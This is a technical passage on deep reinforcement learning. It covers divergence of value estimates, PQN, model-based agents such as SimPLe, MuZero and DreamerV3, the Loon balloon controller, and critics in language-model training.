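To find out how often the triad causes trouble in practice, van Hasselt and colleagues varied each ingredient by degrees. They changed the amount of bootstrapping by using one, three or ten real rewards in the target, and changed the function approximator by using four network sizes. They made the updates more or less off-policy with seven replay settings. One sampled uniformly, and the other six used three strengths of prioritised replay, each with and without the weights that correct for oversampling.

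They also compared four ways of computing the bootstrap value, which differ in whether the current network or the target network chooses and evaluates the next action:

| Method | Chooses the action | Evaluates the action | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Current network | Current network | 61% |
| Inverse double Q-learning | Target network | Current network | 33% |
| Target Q-learning, as in the 2015 DQN | Target network | Target network | Below 33% |
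| Double Q-learning, as in Double DQN | Current network | Target network | About 10% |

This makes 4 × 3 × 4 × 7 = 336 settings. They trained each one three times on each of 57 games, for 57,456 runs. Each run lasted about 20 million frames, a tenth as long as DQN's original training.

The last column of the table depends on how van Hasselt and colleagues define soft divergence. With DQN's clipped rewards and discount factor, every return lies between −100 and 100, and they call it soft divergence when an estimate goes outside this range. An estimate of 60 for a state worth 10 would not count, even though it is badly wrong.

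Later papers sometimes describe this inaccurately. *Qgraph-Bounded Q-Learning* (Hoppe and Toussaint, 2020) uses the correct definition in its own experiment, but its review of earlier work describes soft divergence as frequent under- or overestimation, which would include the 60. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2018 experiments for value estimates that grow without bound, although no run showed this.

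### What made the estimates unstable

In many runs the estimates rose quickly to more than a million but typically fell back below 100, much as in the example with the extra number u. Van Hasselt and colleagues counted divergence as unbounded only if the numbers became too large for the computer to represent, which never happened.

Checking for overflow is a lenient test of divergence. The experiments used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's steps so that a huge error does not produce a proportionally huge step. Bu and colleagues cite an analysis in which the values of a multilayer critic trained with Adam grow as a power of the number of updates, rather than exponentially as in the two-state example. Such growth could continue through an entire run without exceeding the computer's limit. The runs that recovered are therefore better evidence of stability than the absence of overflow.

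Among the four methods, evaluating actions with the target network made the largest difference to stability. But inverse double Q-learning, which selects actions with the target network and evaluates them with the current one, still had about half as many unstable runs as plain Q-learning. Van Hasselt and colleagues concluded that overestimation also contributes to instability. In the two-state example, however, a target network only slows the growth of w, as it did in the earlier example of a moving target.

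Longer returns made soft divergence much less common. Plain Q-learning diverged softly in 94% of runs with one-step targets and in 21% with ten-step targets. Stronger prioritised replay made soft divergence more common, raising the rate from 52% to 77% for Q-learning and from 2% to 23% for double Q-learning. Strong prioritisation resembles updating state 1 much more often than state 2, because it moves the training data further from what the policy would produce.

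The researchers had expected larger networks to be more stable because they would behave more like tables, but plain Q-learning diverged softly in 53% of runs with small networks and 67% with larger ones. With double Q-learning, the rate was about 10% at every size.

All these percentages are averages over the other settings, many of which nobody would choose, so they are not estimates of how often a sensibly configured DQN goes wrong. The 2% for double Q-learning with uniform replay comes from a setup closer to normal practice.

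Hoppe and Toussaint looked for the kind of data that causes soft divergence. They built a problem with three states, one of which ended the episode, and trained a small critic on all 15 combinations of four recorded steps, with ten random starts for each. When a step led straight to the end, the estimates were almost perfect, because the target was then just the reward. When the recorded steps reached the end later, the estimates varied slightly more between runs. They varied most when the steps formed a loop with no recorded way out, as happens when an agent gets stuck. Every target in such a loop contains another estimate, so no target is certain to be right.

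### Unstable estimates and scores

Settings with realistic values tended to score higher than settings with impossible ones. Prioritising too heavily was associated with both inflated values and poor play. But some Q-learning agents predicted values of around 1,000 and still played reasonably well, presumably because the estimates were inflated by similar amounts and their ranking stayed the same. Larger networks scored better, even though they were less stable with plain Q-learning.

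The setting with the highest median human-normalised score, about 75%, used a large network, uniform replay, ten-step returns and plain Q-learning, with no target network. It was the best of 336 settings, so luck may have played a part. A target network might also have mattered more in a longer run. Still, the result shows that long returns can make up for a missing target network.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning (2026)* gives the usual explanation for DQN's success, which is that replay and target networks made learning stable enough in practice, though they didn't eliminate the instability. The 2018 experiments support the claim about target networks but don't test replay, because every agent used it. They also add another reason, which is that a deep network's values can become absurd and then return to a plausible range.

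Bad estimates affect the agent even after they recover. Suppose two actions are worth 5 and 8, and for a while the network predicts 40,000 and 30,000. These agents took the action with the highest estimate 99% of the time, so they would almost always choose the worse one. The replay memory held a million steps, or 4 million frames. If the values stayed inflated for longer than that, the memory would contain only steps taken while they were inflated. Even after the estimates recovered, the agent would have little experience of the better action. In a game this only wastes time, but a robot could damage something in the meantime. Checking the values at the end of training would not reveal the problem, because by then they would all be below 100. In the published learning curves for Alien and Ms. Pac-Man, high values and low scores tended to occur together early in training.

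### PQN: Q-learning without replay or a target network

In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024), Gallici, Fellows and colleagues tested whether DQN needs its two stabilising devices by removing both. On Atari, their agent, the parallelised Q-network (PQN), plays 128 copies of the game at once for 32 steps each, which gives 4,096 new steps. It makes 64 updates on them, using each step twice, then throws them away and continues playing.

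Varied experience from many games partly replaces experience replay, as it does in the parallel agent that Silver describes. The data are also recent, so the updates are less off-policy, but they are not fully on-policy because PQN still explores ε-greedily.

PQN works backwards through each run of 32 steps to compute its targets:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\big[\lambda R_{t+1} + (1-\lambda)\max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a')\big]$$

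λ controls how much the target relies on later rewards rather than the network's estimate for the next state. With λ at 0, the target is the same as in ordinary one-step Q-learning, and with λ at 1, the agent adds up all the rewards in the run before bootstrapping. Suppose the reward is 1, the target already computed for the next step is 3.0, the network's highest value there is 2.6, and γ is 0.99. With λ at 0.65, which worked best on Atari, the target is 1 + 0.99 × (0.65 × 3.0 + 0.35 × 2.6) = 3.83.

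The remaining change is layer normalisation, or LayerNorm. For each input separately, it subtracts the average of a layer's outputs from each output, then divides by their standard deviation. Outputs of 2, 4, 6 and 8 become about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so do outputs of 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. Growth in the network's internal features can therefore no longer make the values explode.

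### What the theory of PQN guarantees

Gallici and colleagues analysed a network with LayerNorm before its final layer, scaled so that the vector of normalised outputs has a length of at most 1. With a common type of unit, no Q-value can then exceed the length of the final layer's weight vector in magnitude. If that length is 50, every prediction lies between −50 and 50, even for actions that aren't in the data.

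The final weights could still grow, so the researchers added an ℓ² penalty, which pulls weights towards 0. They proved that the estimates converge, even on off-policy data, with LayerNorm, this penalty, suitably decreasing step sizes and a wide enough network. Murphy at one point says the result shows that LayerNorm in the final layer is sufficient, which leaves out the penalty and the width.

The guarantee depends on the assumption that the weights stay within a bounded region. It also requires a wide enough network, but the proof gives no minimum width. The estimates converge to a point where the average update is zero, but they may still be wrong there. A penalty that is too strong would also pull all the predictions towards 0.

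Gallici and colleagues also identify a source of instability that comes from the network's nonlinearity and does not require off-policy data. In their analysis, it fades as a normalised network gets wider. This finding qualifies the common claim, made in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics (2026)*, that any two of the triad's three ingredients are safe together. That claim is a reasonable rule for linear approximators.

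The PQN researchers tested the theory on Baird's problem from 1995, which has seven states and no rewards. One of its two actions always leads to the seventh state. The agent has to estimate the value of a policy that always takes this action, using data in which the action occurs only one time in seven. An ordinary learner's weights grow without limit. LayerNorm with a small penalty kept the estimates stable, mostly because of LayerNorm. The researchers used no penalty in any of their other experiments, so the theorem does not strictly cover the agents that produced PQN's main results.

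### PQN's results on Atari

The table compares PQN with Rainbow and with PPO, a widely used policy gradient method. Atari-10 is a set of ten games chosen to estimate the median score over all 57 Atari games.

| Agent | Frames | Hours per game | Updates | Atari-10 score | Median, 57 games | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 200 million | 2.5 | 780,000 | 165% | – | – |
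| PQN | 200 million | 1 | 780,000 | 191% | – | – |
| PQN | 400 million | 2 | 1.4 million | 243% | 245% | 40 |
| Rainbow | 200 million | 100 | 12.5 million | 239% | 230% | 43 |

PQN needed twice as many frames as Rainbow to reach a similar median score, but far less time. Gallici and colleagues call it 50 times faster, based on the 100 hours their table lists for Rainbow. Elsewhere they put Rainbow's training at around three days, which would make PQN about 36 times faster. Part of the speedup comes from running many games at once on modern hardware.

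The comparison also depends on the rules. PQN needed 800 million frames and almost five hours to outperform Rainbow when the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action and losing a life didn't end the training episode. PQN's simple exploration also limits it. It scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where Rainbow scored 384, and 100 in Private Eye, where Rainbow scored 4,234.

With a replay memory of a million steps, PQN reached the same final performance but took about six times as long to train. Removing LayerNorm or setting λ to 0 significantly lowered the Atari-10 scores. The ablations did not test a target network, so they don't show whether one would still help.

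PQN shows that deep Q-learning needs neither a replay memory nor a target network, but it replaces them with other ways of weakening the triad. Parallel play supplies varied and recent data, longer returns reduce bootstrapping, and LayerNorm limits the damage from shared weights. Parallel play requires a simulator that can run many copies with little compute. Someone with one robot or a fixed set of records can't collect fresh data on this scale, and still has good reason to reuse old steps.

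### Later evidence on parallel play and normalisation

Researchers soon used PQN as a standard value-based method in studies of other questions, including *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning (2026)*. It is less clear which of its parts matter most. Gallici and colleagues found that PQN clearly benefits from more parallel games, though it can learn with only a few. *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks (2025)* reports that adding parallel games doesn't significantly improve PQN's performance, and only mildly improves some measures of how the network learns.

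Researchers also disagree about which type of normalisation works best. Batch normalisation, or BatchNorm, rescales each unit's output using its average and spread over a batch of inputs, so a prediction can depend on what else is in the batch. On Atari, applying it throughout the network could lower PQN's scores. It helped in Craftax, a survival game with large, mostly empty observations, where PQN did best with BatchNorm on the input alone. *Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training (2026)* reviews similar disagreements about other agents, with BatchNorm performing better than LayerNorm in one analysis and worse in another.

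Part of the difficulty with BatchNorm may be that the network processes different kinds of input when it predicts, computes targets and chooses actions, as *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning (2026)* points out. Averages that suit one use may not suit the others. LayerNorm avoids this problem because it normalizes each input separately.

Bu and colleagues studied divergence under conditions that make it likely. They chose soft actor-critic, which, like TD3, uses two critics to train a policy for continuous movements. The critics had 2,048 units in each hidden layer and no normalisation, and in the main experiments they were updated four times for every step of play. A run stopped automatically if the critic's loss exceeded 10⁸ or its average value exceeded 10⁶.

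On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, the guard stopped 31 of 64 runs within 80,000 steps, although the runs differed only in their random seeds. In 78% of the pairs of runs that could be compared, the run whose values grew faster up to step 15,000 was stopped first. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the figure was 98%. At step 15,000, the values in runs that the guard later stopped were still typically less than a hundredth of the level that triggers it.

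The paper's title calls this growth unrecoverable, but the guard ended each failing run, so nobody could observe whether the values would have recovered. The guard would also have stopped the 2018 agents whose values passed a million and came back down.

Adding LayerNorm to the critic prevented these failures. In 32 pairs of Walker2d runs with matching seeds, the guard stopped 17 of the runs without LayerNorm and none with it. But the LayerNorm runs ended with a lower median return. Critics of a more usual size, with two layers of 256 units, kept their values bounded on Walker2d without normalisation, even with 16 updates per step. However, Bu and colleagues followed them for only 40,000 steps.

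## Agents with and without a learned model of the environment

Value estimates can diverge because a bootstrapping agent relies on its own estimates for all rewards beyond the next few. An agent with a model of its environment can instead try out actions in the model and add up the predicted rewards. However, most deep reinforcement learning agents in practical use do not learn such a model, and few of them are versions of DQN.

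### Which model-free methods people use

The usual choice is PPO, the policy gradient method used as a baseline for PQN. In each round it plays with its current policy, uses a critic to estimate whether each action turned out better than expected, and makes the better actions more likely. It limits how much the policy can change in a round, and discards the data afterwards. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes PPO as a standard algorithm in the field. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) lists team video games, drone racing and large language models among PPO's uses. DQN needs a short list of actions, so it is unsuitable for most robots. For continuous movements, many researchers prefer actor-critic methods such as TD3, which reuse old data.

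These examples are not a count of deployed systems, and they cover only agents that learn by trial and error. Engineers have planned with models for decades in model-predictive control, which repeatedly simulates the next stretch of time and picks the best course of action. But *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) points out that people have traditionally built those models by hand. The claim that model-free methods dominate is therefore reasonable for deep reinforcement learning, but not for automatic control in general.

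### SimPLe: two hours of play and a learned simulator

Atari allows a closer comparison, because agents of both kinds have played the same games. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimPLe, a model-based agent designed to learn from little data. Its model is a neural network that predicts the next frame and the reward from the last four frames and an action.

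SimPLe first plays 6,400 real steps with random actions. In each round after that, it trains the model on the recorded frames, trains a PPO policy inside the model, and plays another 6,400 real steps with that policy. After 15 rounds it has taken 102,400 real steps, or just under two hours of play, and 15.2 million simulated steps, about 150 for each real one.

A predicted frame can look almost right and still be useless if it gets a small object wrong, such as the ball in Pong, which covers only a few pixels. SimPLe stops training on any pixel whose colour the network already predicts with more than 97% confidence, so that large areas of background do not outweigh small objects in training. The model also has to represent chance. In Kung Fu Master, the screen looks the same each time the player has beaten a group of opponents, so it does not show who will come next. A deterministic model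 tends to blur the possible outcomes together, so SimPLe's model samples one and draws it sharply.

Kaiser and colleagues compared SimPLe with Rainbow on 26 games. Rainbow needed at least twice as many steps to reach SimPLe's score in more than half of them, and more than ten times as many in Freeway. SimPLe's advantage disappeared with more data, and plain PPO matched it by 500,000 steps. The choice of games may have made both agents look better than they are, since the researchers selected those in which SimPLe or Rainbow did better than random play after 100,000 steps.

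### A replay memory as a substitute for a model

Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides argue that DQN's replay memory already functions much like a model, because it can return the reward and next state for every step it has stored. Suppose the memory holds a step in which the agent turned left at a junction and reached a door. Given the same junction and action, a learned model can at best return the same door, but it needs more computation than the memory does and may be wrong. They therefore expected no benefit from a learned model that only generates single steps from recorded states.

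An agent can also plan with a memory of past experience, if planning means using extra computation to improve predictions without new data. In a small grid world, an agent that used Q-learning with replay and one that used Q-learning with a learned model improved at a similar rate as they made more updates per real step.

Unlike a model, a memory can't supply the outcome of an action the agent never tried at the junction, or of any action in a place it never visited. SimPLe uses its model to predict such outcomes, because its policy chooses its own actions for up to 50 imagined steps. The argument about single steps therefore does not decide whether SimPLe's model was worth having.

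To test that, van Hasselt and colleagues retuned Rainbow for the same two hours of play. Their version updated after every step instead of every fourth, used 20 real rewards in its targets instead of three, and began learning after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000. It matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 steps, was about 25% ahead by 100,000, and scored higher than SimPLe in 17 of the 26 games. It trained on 3.2 million replayed steps, while SimPLe trained on 15.2 million steps generated by its model.

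That comparison used the scores in the first version of the SimPLe paper. Kaiser and colleagues later improved their agent and reported a tie, with each method ahead in 13 games. Their original Rainbow baseline had been tuned for runs of a million steps, ten times the length of the test, so much of SimPLe's apparent advantage came from the baseline's settings. Rainbow also needs less computation to reach the tie, since drawing a stored step takes far less than predicting a new frame.

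A learned model can also bring back the deadly triad. In the two-state example, the predictions are w and 2w, there are no rewards, and γ is 0.99. Suppose a model leads to either state with equal probability, wherever the agent starts. If more than 68% of the updates start from state 1, w grows without limit, even if the model is perfectly accurate. The model leads to state 2 more often than the agent updates it, and the updates from state 2, which lower w, are too rare to offset the growth. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that uniform replay of complete episodes avoids this problem for a linear approximator that evaluates the average policy in the memory. With such replay, the agent also updates every state that a stored step leads to, unless the episode ends there.

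They expected a learned model to help more in two other uses. One is choosing the next action by looking ahead from the current state, which the memory has probably never contained. Model errors do less damage in this use because, if the model predicts a shortcut that doesn't exist, the agent tries it and collects the data that corrects the model.

The other use of a model is planning backwards. The agent takes a real state, uses the model to predict which earlier state and action could have led there, and updates the value of that earlier state. If the model is wrong, the agent has changed the value of a state that may never occur, whereas a wrong forward step changes the value of a real one. In a maze of four rooms, backward planning learned faster than forward planning. With random movements added, the forward planner never reached the best policy. When movements were predictable, plain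 replay matched or beat both by the end.

### MuZero: planning without predicting the screen

MuZero looks ahead from the current state, as van Hasselt and colleagues recommended. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) built it from three connected networks in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. The first turns recent screens into a hidden state, which is a block of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state rather than a picture of the next screen. The third takes a hidden state and outputs its value and a probability for each action.

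Before each decision, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search over predicted futures. Each simulation follows actions that have high values, high probabilities or few visits, until it reaches a state the search has not tried. It adds that state to the tree and uses its value to update the estimates along the path. If a path has predicted rewards of 1 and 0 and ends in a state worth 5, then with γ = 0.997 the estimate for the first action is 1 + 0.997² × 5 = 5.97. The search averages such estimates over many simulations.

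In Atari, MuZero runs 50 simulations per decision. If 30 of them start by moving left, 12 by moving right and 8 by firing, MuZero trains its action probabilities towards 60%, 24% and 16%. It also trains its predicted rewards and values to match what happened in the game. The hidden states only have to support these predictions, so they can leave out anything irrelevant to the score.

The table gives human-normalised scores over 57 games. MuZero Reanalyze is a version of MuZero that needs less data because it repeats the search on stored steps with newer weights, combining a learned model with replay.

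| Agent | Learned model | Frames per game | Training time | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | No | 37.5 billion | 5 days | 1,921% | 4,025% |
| MuZero | Yes | 20 billion | 12 hours | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| Rainbow | No | 200 million | 10 days | 231% | – |
| LASER | No | 200 million | – | 431% | – |
| MuZero Reanalyze | Yes | 200 million | 12 hours | 731% | 2,169% |

MuZero's training times understate how much computation it used. Training on each Atari game took 12 hours on 40 of Google's specialised chips, called TPUs, which amounts to 480 chip-hours per game and about 27,000 for all 57. MuZero also scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge and did worse than random play in Skiing, so planning did not solve the problem of finding distant rewards or tracing them back to earlier actions.

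To test what the model contributed, Schrittwieser and colleagues retrained MuZero's network on Ms. Pac-Man with ordinary Q-learning and no search. This version learned more slowly than MuZero and reached a much lower final score, which is good evidence that search produced better training targets, though it comes from one game. Search mattered much less after training. Across the Atari games, MuZero played well with a single simulation, which amounts to no lookahead, and gained little from more than about 100.

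### DreamerV3: learning inside imagined play

Hafner and colleagues' DreamerV3 uses its model only for training. Like SimPLe, it learns a policy from simulated experience, but its model predicts compact codes instead of full pictures. A recurrent network predicts the next code, the reward and whether the episode continues. A decoder learns to rebuild the original picture from the code, so the code must keep most of what is on the screen.

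DreamerV3's policy and critic learn from imagined runs of 16 steps that start from recorded situations. The critic estimates the rewards that would come after each run ends. Its training targets combine imagined rewards with its estimates, using the same λ formula as PQN. During play, the policy picks each action without looking ahead.

Hafner and colleagues' DreamerV3 outperformed specialised agents on over 150 tasks, using the same settings for all of them. It was also the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a staged series of easier tasks. Each agent trained on a single graphics processor, far less hardware than MuZero used. On Atari, DreamerV3 beat PPO, DQN and Rainbow when Fujimoto and colleagues compared them over 10 million frames.

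### Why most agents go without a model

One reason is that a model's errors compound. If each imagined step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the probability that all 50 steps of a SimPLe run are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The probability is 85% for DreamerV3's 16 steps and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 steps. If each step were right 99.9% of the time, all 50 steps would be right 95% of the time.

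This calculation can be wrong in either direction. Many errors are harmless, such as a wrong colour in the background, but a harmful one can take the model into situations it has never seen, where its next prediction is less reliable. In tests of SimPLe, runs of 25 and 50 steps did about equally well, and runs of 100 steps did slightly worse. When Kaiser and colleagues used runs of 1,000 steps on Seaquest and no longer started them from random recorded states, performance was much worse. Model-based agents therefore keep their imagined runs short and rely on a learned value for the rest, so errors in the value function affect them too.

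Planning also takes time at each decision. A deep Q-network estimates the value of every action in one pass through the network. MuZero runs 50 simulations per decision in Atari, so making 15 decisions a second in real time would require 750 simulations a second. In Go, it runs 800 simulations per move, which take about a tenth of a second. That is fast enough for Go but may be too slow for a robot that is losing its balance. DreamerV3 avoids this delay by not planning when it acts.

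Agents with a learned model have more parts, which means more code and computation, but they don't always need more tuning. SimPLe needs a video model, a policy and a schedule for alternating between them, and each part can fail. But DreamerV3 used the same settings on all its tasks, while popular model-free methods need different settings for different tasks. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that TD3's usual learning rate is 16 times Rainbow's, and that Rainbow's target network is effectively updated 40 times less often than TD3's.

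Perhaps the strongest reason is that simulators make experience easy to collect. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), trained a four-legged robot with PPO in thousands of parallel simulations. It learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes, and they transferred the policy to a real robot. Sony's racing agent, Gran Turismo Sophy, learned inside the racing game, using critics that predict a distribution of returns. A simulator is also a model, but people wrote it, so the agent doesn't have to learn one.

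### The Loon balloon controller

Alphabet's company Loon used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access. The balloons had no engines to push them sideways, so to stay near a ground station they had to rise or sink into a layer of wind that blew in a useful direction. *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (Bellemare, Candido and colleagues, 2020) describes a controller descended from DQN that did this on real flights.

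Every three minutes, the controller chose whether the balloon should go up, go down or stay at the same height. It received a reward of 1 while the balloon was within 50 km of the station. Just outside that range the reward dropped to 0.4, and it halved with every further 100 km, so a balloon 150 km away earned 0.2. The sudden drop made staying in range much better than hovering just beyond it, and the gradual decline meant that the controller still earned more by bringing a distant balloon closer. Using power to change height reduced the reward.

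The value network predicted a distribution of returns, as C51 does, but it learned the returns at fixed probabilities, called quantiles, instead of learning the probabilities of a fixed list of returns. With four equally likely quantiles of 20, 60, 90 and 110, the Q-value would be their average, 70. To learn the return that only 10% of outcomes fall below, training raises the estimate with a weight of 0.1 when the outcome is higher and lowers it with a weight of 0.9 when the outcome is lower. These adjustments cancel out when one outcome in ten is lower. Because this method needs no fixed range of returns, it avoids the cap that made Rainbow underestimate large ones.

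The controller learned entirely in simulation. Records of past winds are incomplete, so the researchers added random variations to them, which kept the controller from relying on details that might be wrong. Its inputs included wind forecasts and an estimate of how uncertain each one was, but it did not learn to predict the winds or search through possible routes. Bellemare and colleagues argue that forecast errors, sparse measurements and the need to decide in real time ruled out conventional control methods.

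In a 39-day controlled experiment over the Pacific, the learned controller outperformed Loon's previous algorithm, StationSeeker. This shows that a value function trained in simulation can work in an uncertain physical setting. But StationSeeker was designed by hand, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent that learned a model of the winds would have done better.

### MR.Q: a model used only for its features

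Learning a model can help an agent learn, but planning with it takes time, so one compromise is to train a model and never use it for planning. BBF already did this by predicting its own future features. MR.Q, a 2025 agent by Fujimoto and colleagues, extends the idea to many kinds of task. They hypothesize that the main benefit of learning a model is the features it produces.

MR.Q turns each state and action into 512 features. It learns to predict five steps of rewards, next-state features and episode endings from these features alone. Two critics and a policy learn from the same features, using a version of TD3 whose targets include three real rewards.

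Part of the motivation for MR.Q is a theorem about linear value functions. With fixed features, learning values directly gives the same result as fitting a linear model of rewards and next features and then adding up its predicted rewards. The model's prediction error also limits the error in those values, so features that make prediction easy should make values easy to learn. MR.Q uses nonlinear critics, for which the guarantee doesn't hold exactly.

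MR.Q used the same settings on all 118 tasks. It had the highest average score on two collections of simulated robot tasks, one with images as input and one without. On a third collection, it scored slightly lower than TD7, a specialised model-free agent. On Atari, it scored higher than PPO, DQN and Rainbow but lower than DreamerV3, which used 40 times as many weights. DreamerV3 did worse than TD3 on the third robot collection and failed to learn the simulated dog and humanoid tasks at all.

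When Fujimoto and colleagues trained MR.Q's features only through the critics, without the prediction tasks, its average Atari score after a million steps fell by 78 percentage points. This result supports their hypothesis, but it doesn't test whether planning would have helped further. The other agents in the main comparison used their default settings. Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that MR.Q is not equipped for tasks that require difficult exploration.

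Newer model-free agents, such as BBF and the 2026 agent by Chen and colleagues, have also done well on the two-hour Atari benchmark that SimPLe introduced. These results show that planning is not necessary for fast learning on the standard benchmarks, where simulators are available and goals are fixed.

### Where a learned model earns its cost

Board games are the clearest case for planning. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces programs that combine search with position evaluation, from Alan Turing's 1952 proposal to AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, was given the rules of each game. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, even though it had to learn the rules. Its play also kept improving with search times of up to 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training. One move can decide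 a game of Go many turns later, and a value network is unlikely to judge every such position correctly in a single pass.

Scarce data is another reason to learn a model. SimPLe's lead over Rainbow disappeared once researchers retuned Rainbow, but EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero introduced in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021), reached human level with two hours of play. BBF did the same without planning two years later. Someone with one robot and no good simulator may accept extra computation to avoid weeks of wear on the robot.

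A model also helps when the goal changes. If the reward in a maze moves from one exit to another, an agent that knows where each action leads can compute new values without taking another step. A Q-learner has to relearn its values because they all refer to the old exit. How much a model helps depends on what it represents. MuZero's hidden states may omit the new exit because it never affected the score before, while DreamerV3's codes have to retain enough information to redraw the whole screen.

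### What an overseer can inspect before an action

A deep Q-network outputs one number per action. An overseer can use these numbers to spot an impossible prediction or a near tie, but they don't show what the agent expects to happen. A value of 8 could describe a safe route or one that depends on luck. A network like the Loon controller's also estimates how widely the returns could vary. A PPO agent provides the probability of each action and, if its designer keeps the critic, one value for the situation.

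MuZero's search shows which sequences of actions it considered, how often it tried each one, and what rewards and values it predicted. This reveals more of the reasoning behind a move, but the imagined states are blocks of numbers with no fixed meaning. An overseer could see that MuZero predicts a reward after three moves, but not what would earn it. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) is one attempt to interpret these states.

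DreamerV3's model can turn its predictions into video. Given five images of a maze or a walking robot and a list of actions, it produced the next 45 frames, which a person could watch before allowing those actions. But the policy doesn't use such a preview when it acts, so the video wouldn't explain why it chose an action. Running a preview before every decision would also bring back the computation that planning requires. And if each frame independently had a 99% chance of being right, all 45 would be right only 64% of the time.

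## Value estimates in language model training

A language model does not need to learn how its environment behaves, because the next state is the old text plus the token (a word or part of a word) that the model picked. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve language models that have already learned to predict text. For several years the usual method was PPO, which trains a critic alongside the policy. Many developers have since dropped the critic, and researchers disagree about whether to bring it back.

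### Text as a series of actions

The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The language model is the policy, because it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The reward is usually 0 until the answer ends, when the whole answer receives a single score. Designers normally set the discount factor γ to 1, so the return from any point is the final score. A 5,000-token answer is therefore an episode of 5,000 steps with one reward.

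A reward model scores a finished answer, and developers usually train it on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. A critic predicts that score from an unfinished answer. If a correct proof scores 1 and an incorrect one scores 0, and the policy would complete a half-written proof correctly three times in ten, the critic should output 0.3. A stronger policy would succeed more often, so the right prediction depends on the policy, while the reward model's score for a finished proof does not. In mathematics and programming, a simple program that checks the final answer can replace the reward model but not the critic, because an unfinished answer has no final answer to check.

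### How PPO gives credit to tokens

PPO changes a token's probability according to its advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better the token is than the policy's average choice at that point. Adding a token always leads to the same next state, so the token's Q-value is just the value of the longer text plus any immediate reward. PPO can therefore estimate the advantage from two of the critic's predictions:

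$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

If the critic predicts 0.5 before a token and 0.8 after it, δ is 0.3, and PPO makes the token more likely. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds the later errors too, with shrinking weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

λ has the same role as in PQN's targets. At 0, only the first error counts. At 1, with γ also at 1, the predictions in between cancel out and leave the final score minus V(s_t). The table gives the advantages for an answer of three tokens that earns a reward of 1.

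| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's prediction before the token | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Advantage, λ = 0 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Advantage, λ = 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.4 |
| Advantage, λ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Suppose the 0.8 is a mistake and the true value at that point is 0.5. With λ at 0, the first token gets credit of 0.3 although it left the true value unchanged, and the second gets a penalty of 0.2 although it raised the true value by 0.1. With λ at 1, the wrong prediction affects only the second token's advantage. The same 0.8 is subtracted whichever second token the policy picks, so the mistake doesn't favour one token over another.

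*Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) describes the general rule that, with λ at 1, a bad critic makes updates noisier but leaves their average correct. For example, suppose a policy chooses equally often between two last tokens, which earn 1 and 0. Its preference for the first token is a single number. Each update adds half the advantage to that number if the policy picked the first token, and subtracts half the advantage if it picked the second. If the critic correctly predicts 0.5, the preference rises by 0.25 either way. If the critic is stuck at 10, the preference falls by 4.5 after the first token and rises by 5 after the second. The average is still 0.25, but the policy would need a great many samples to benefit from it.

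Even with a good critic, setting λ = 1 gives noisy advantage estimates, because each token's estimate includes the randomness of every token sampled after it. Designers therefore often set λ a little below 1, which makes the critic's accuracy matter more.

### Checking a critic against fresh completions

Because a state is only text, researchers can return to any point in an answer and have the model finish it again. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) used this in *VinePPO* to test PPO's critics. They trained models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion weights on school and competition mathematics, rewarding correct final answers. For the larger model, they generated 256 new completions from each reasoning step and treated the share that were correct as the true value. The standard error of that share is at most about 0.03.

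Kazemnejad and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of this value. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to 65%, and it often gave high values to partial solutions that had little chance of succeeding. Its errors were larger at later steps of a solution. They suggest that first steps resemble the training examples, so the critic can rely on memory, while later steps vary more.

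They also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave its highest value to the best one. For most of training, the critic picked the best step only slightly more often than the 20% expected by chance.

These critics had an explained variance (the share of the variation in scores that their predictions account for) of between 0.7 and 0.9, which is usually taken as a sign of good training. But a critic can reach such values just by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones. Suppose the policy solves half of the problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that outputs 0.95 at every step of an easy problem and 0.05 at every step of a hard one has an explained variance of 0.81, even though its outputs contain no information about which steps help.

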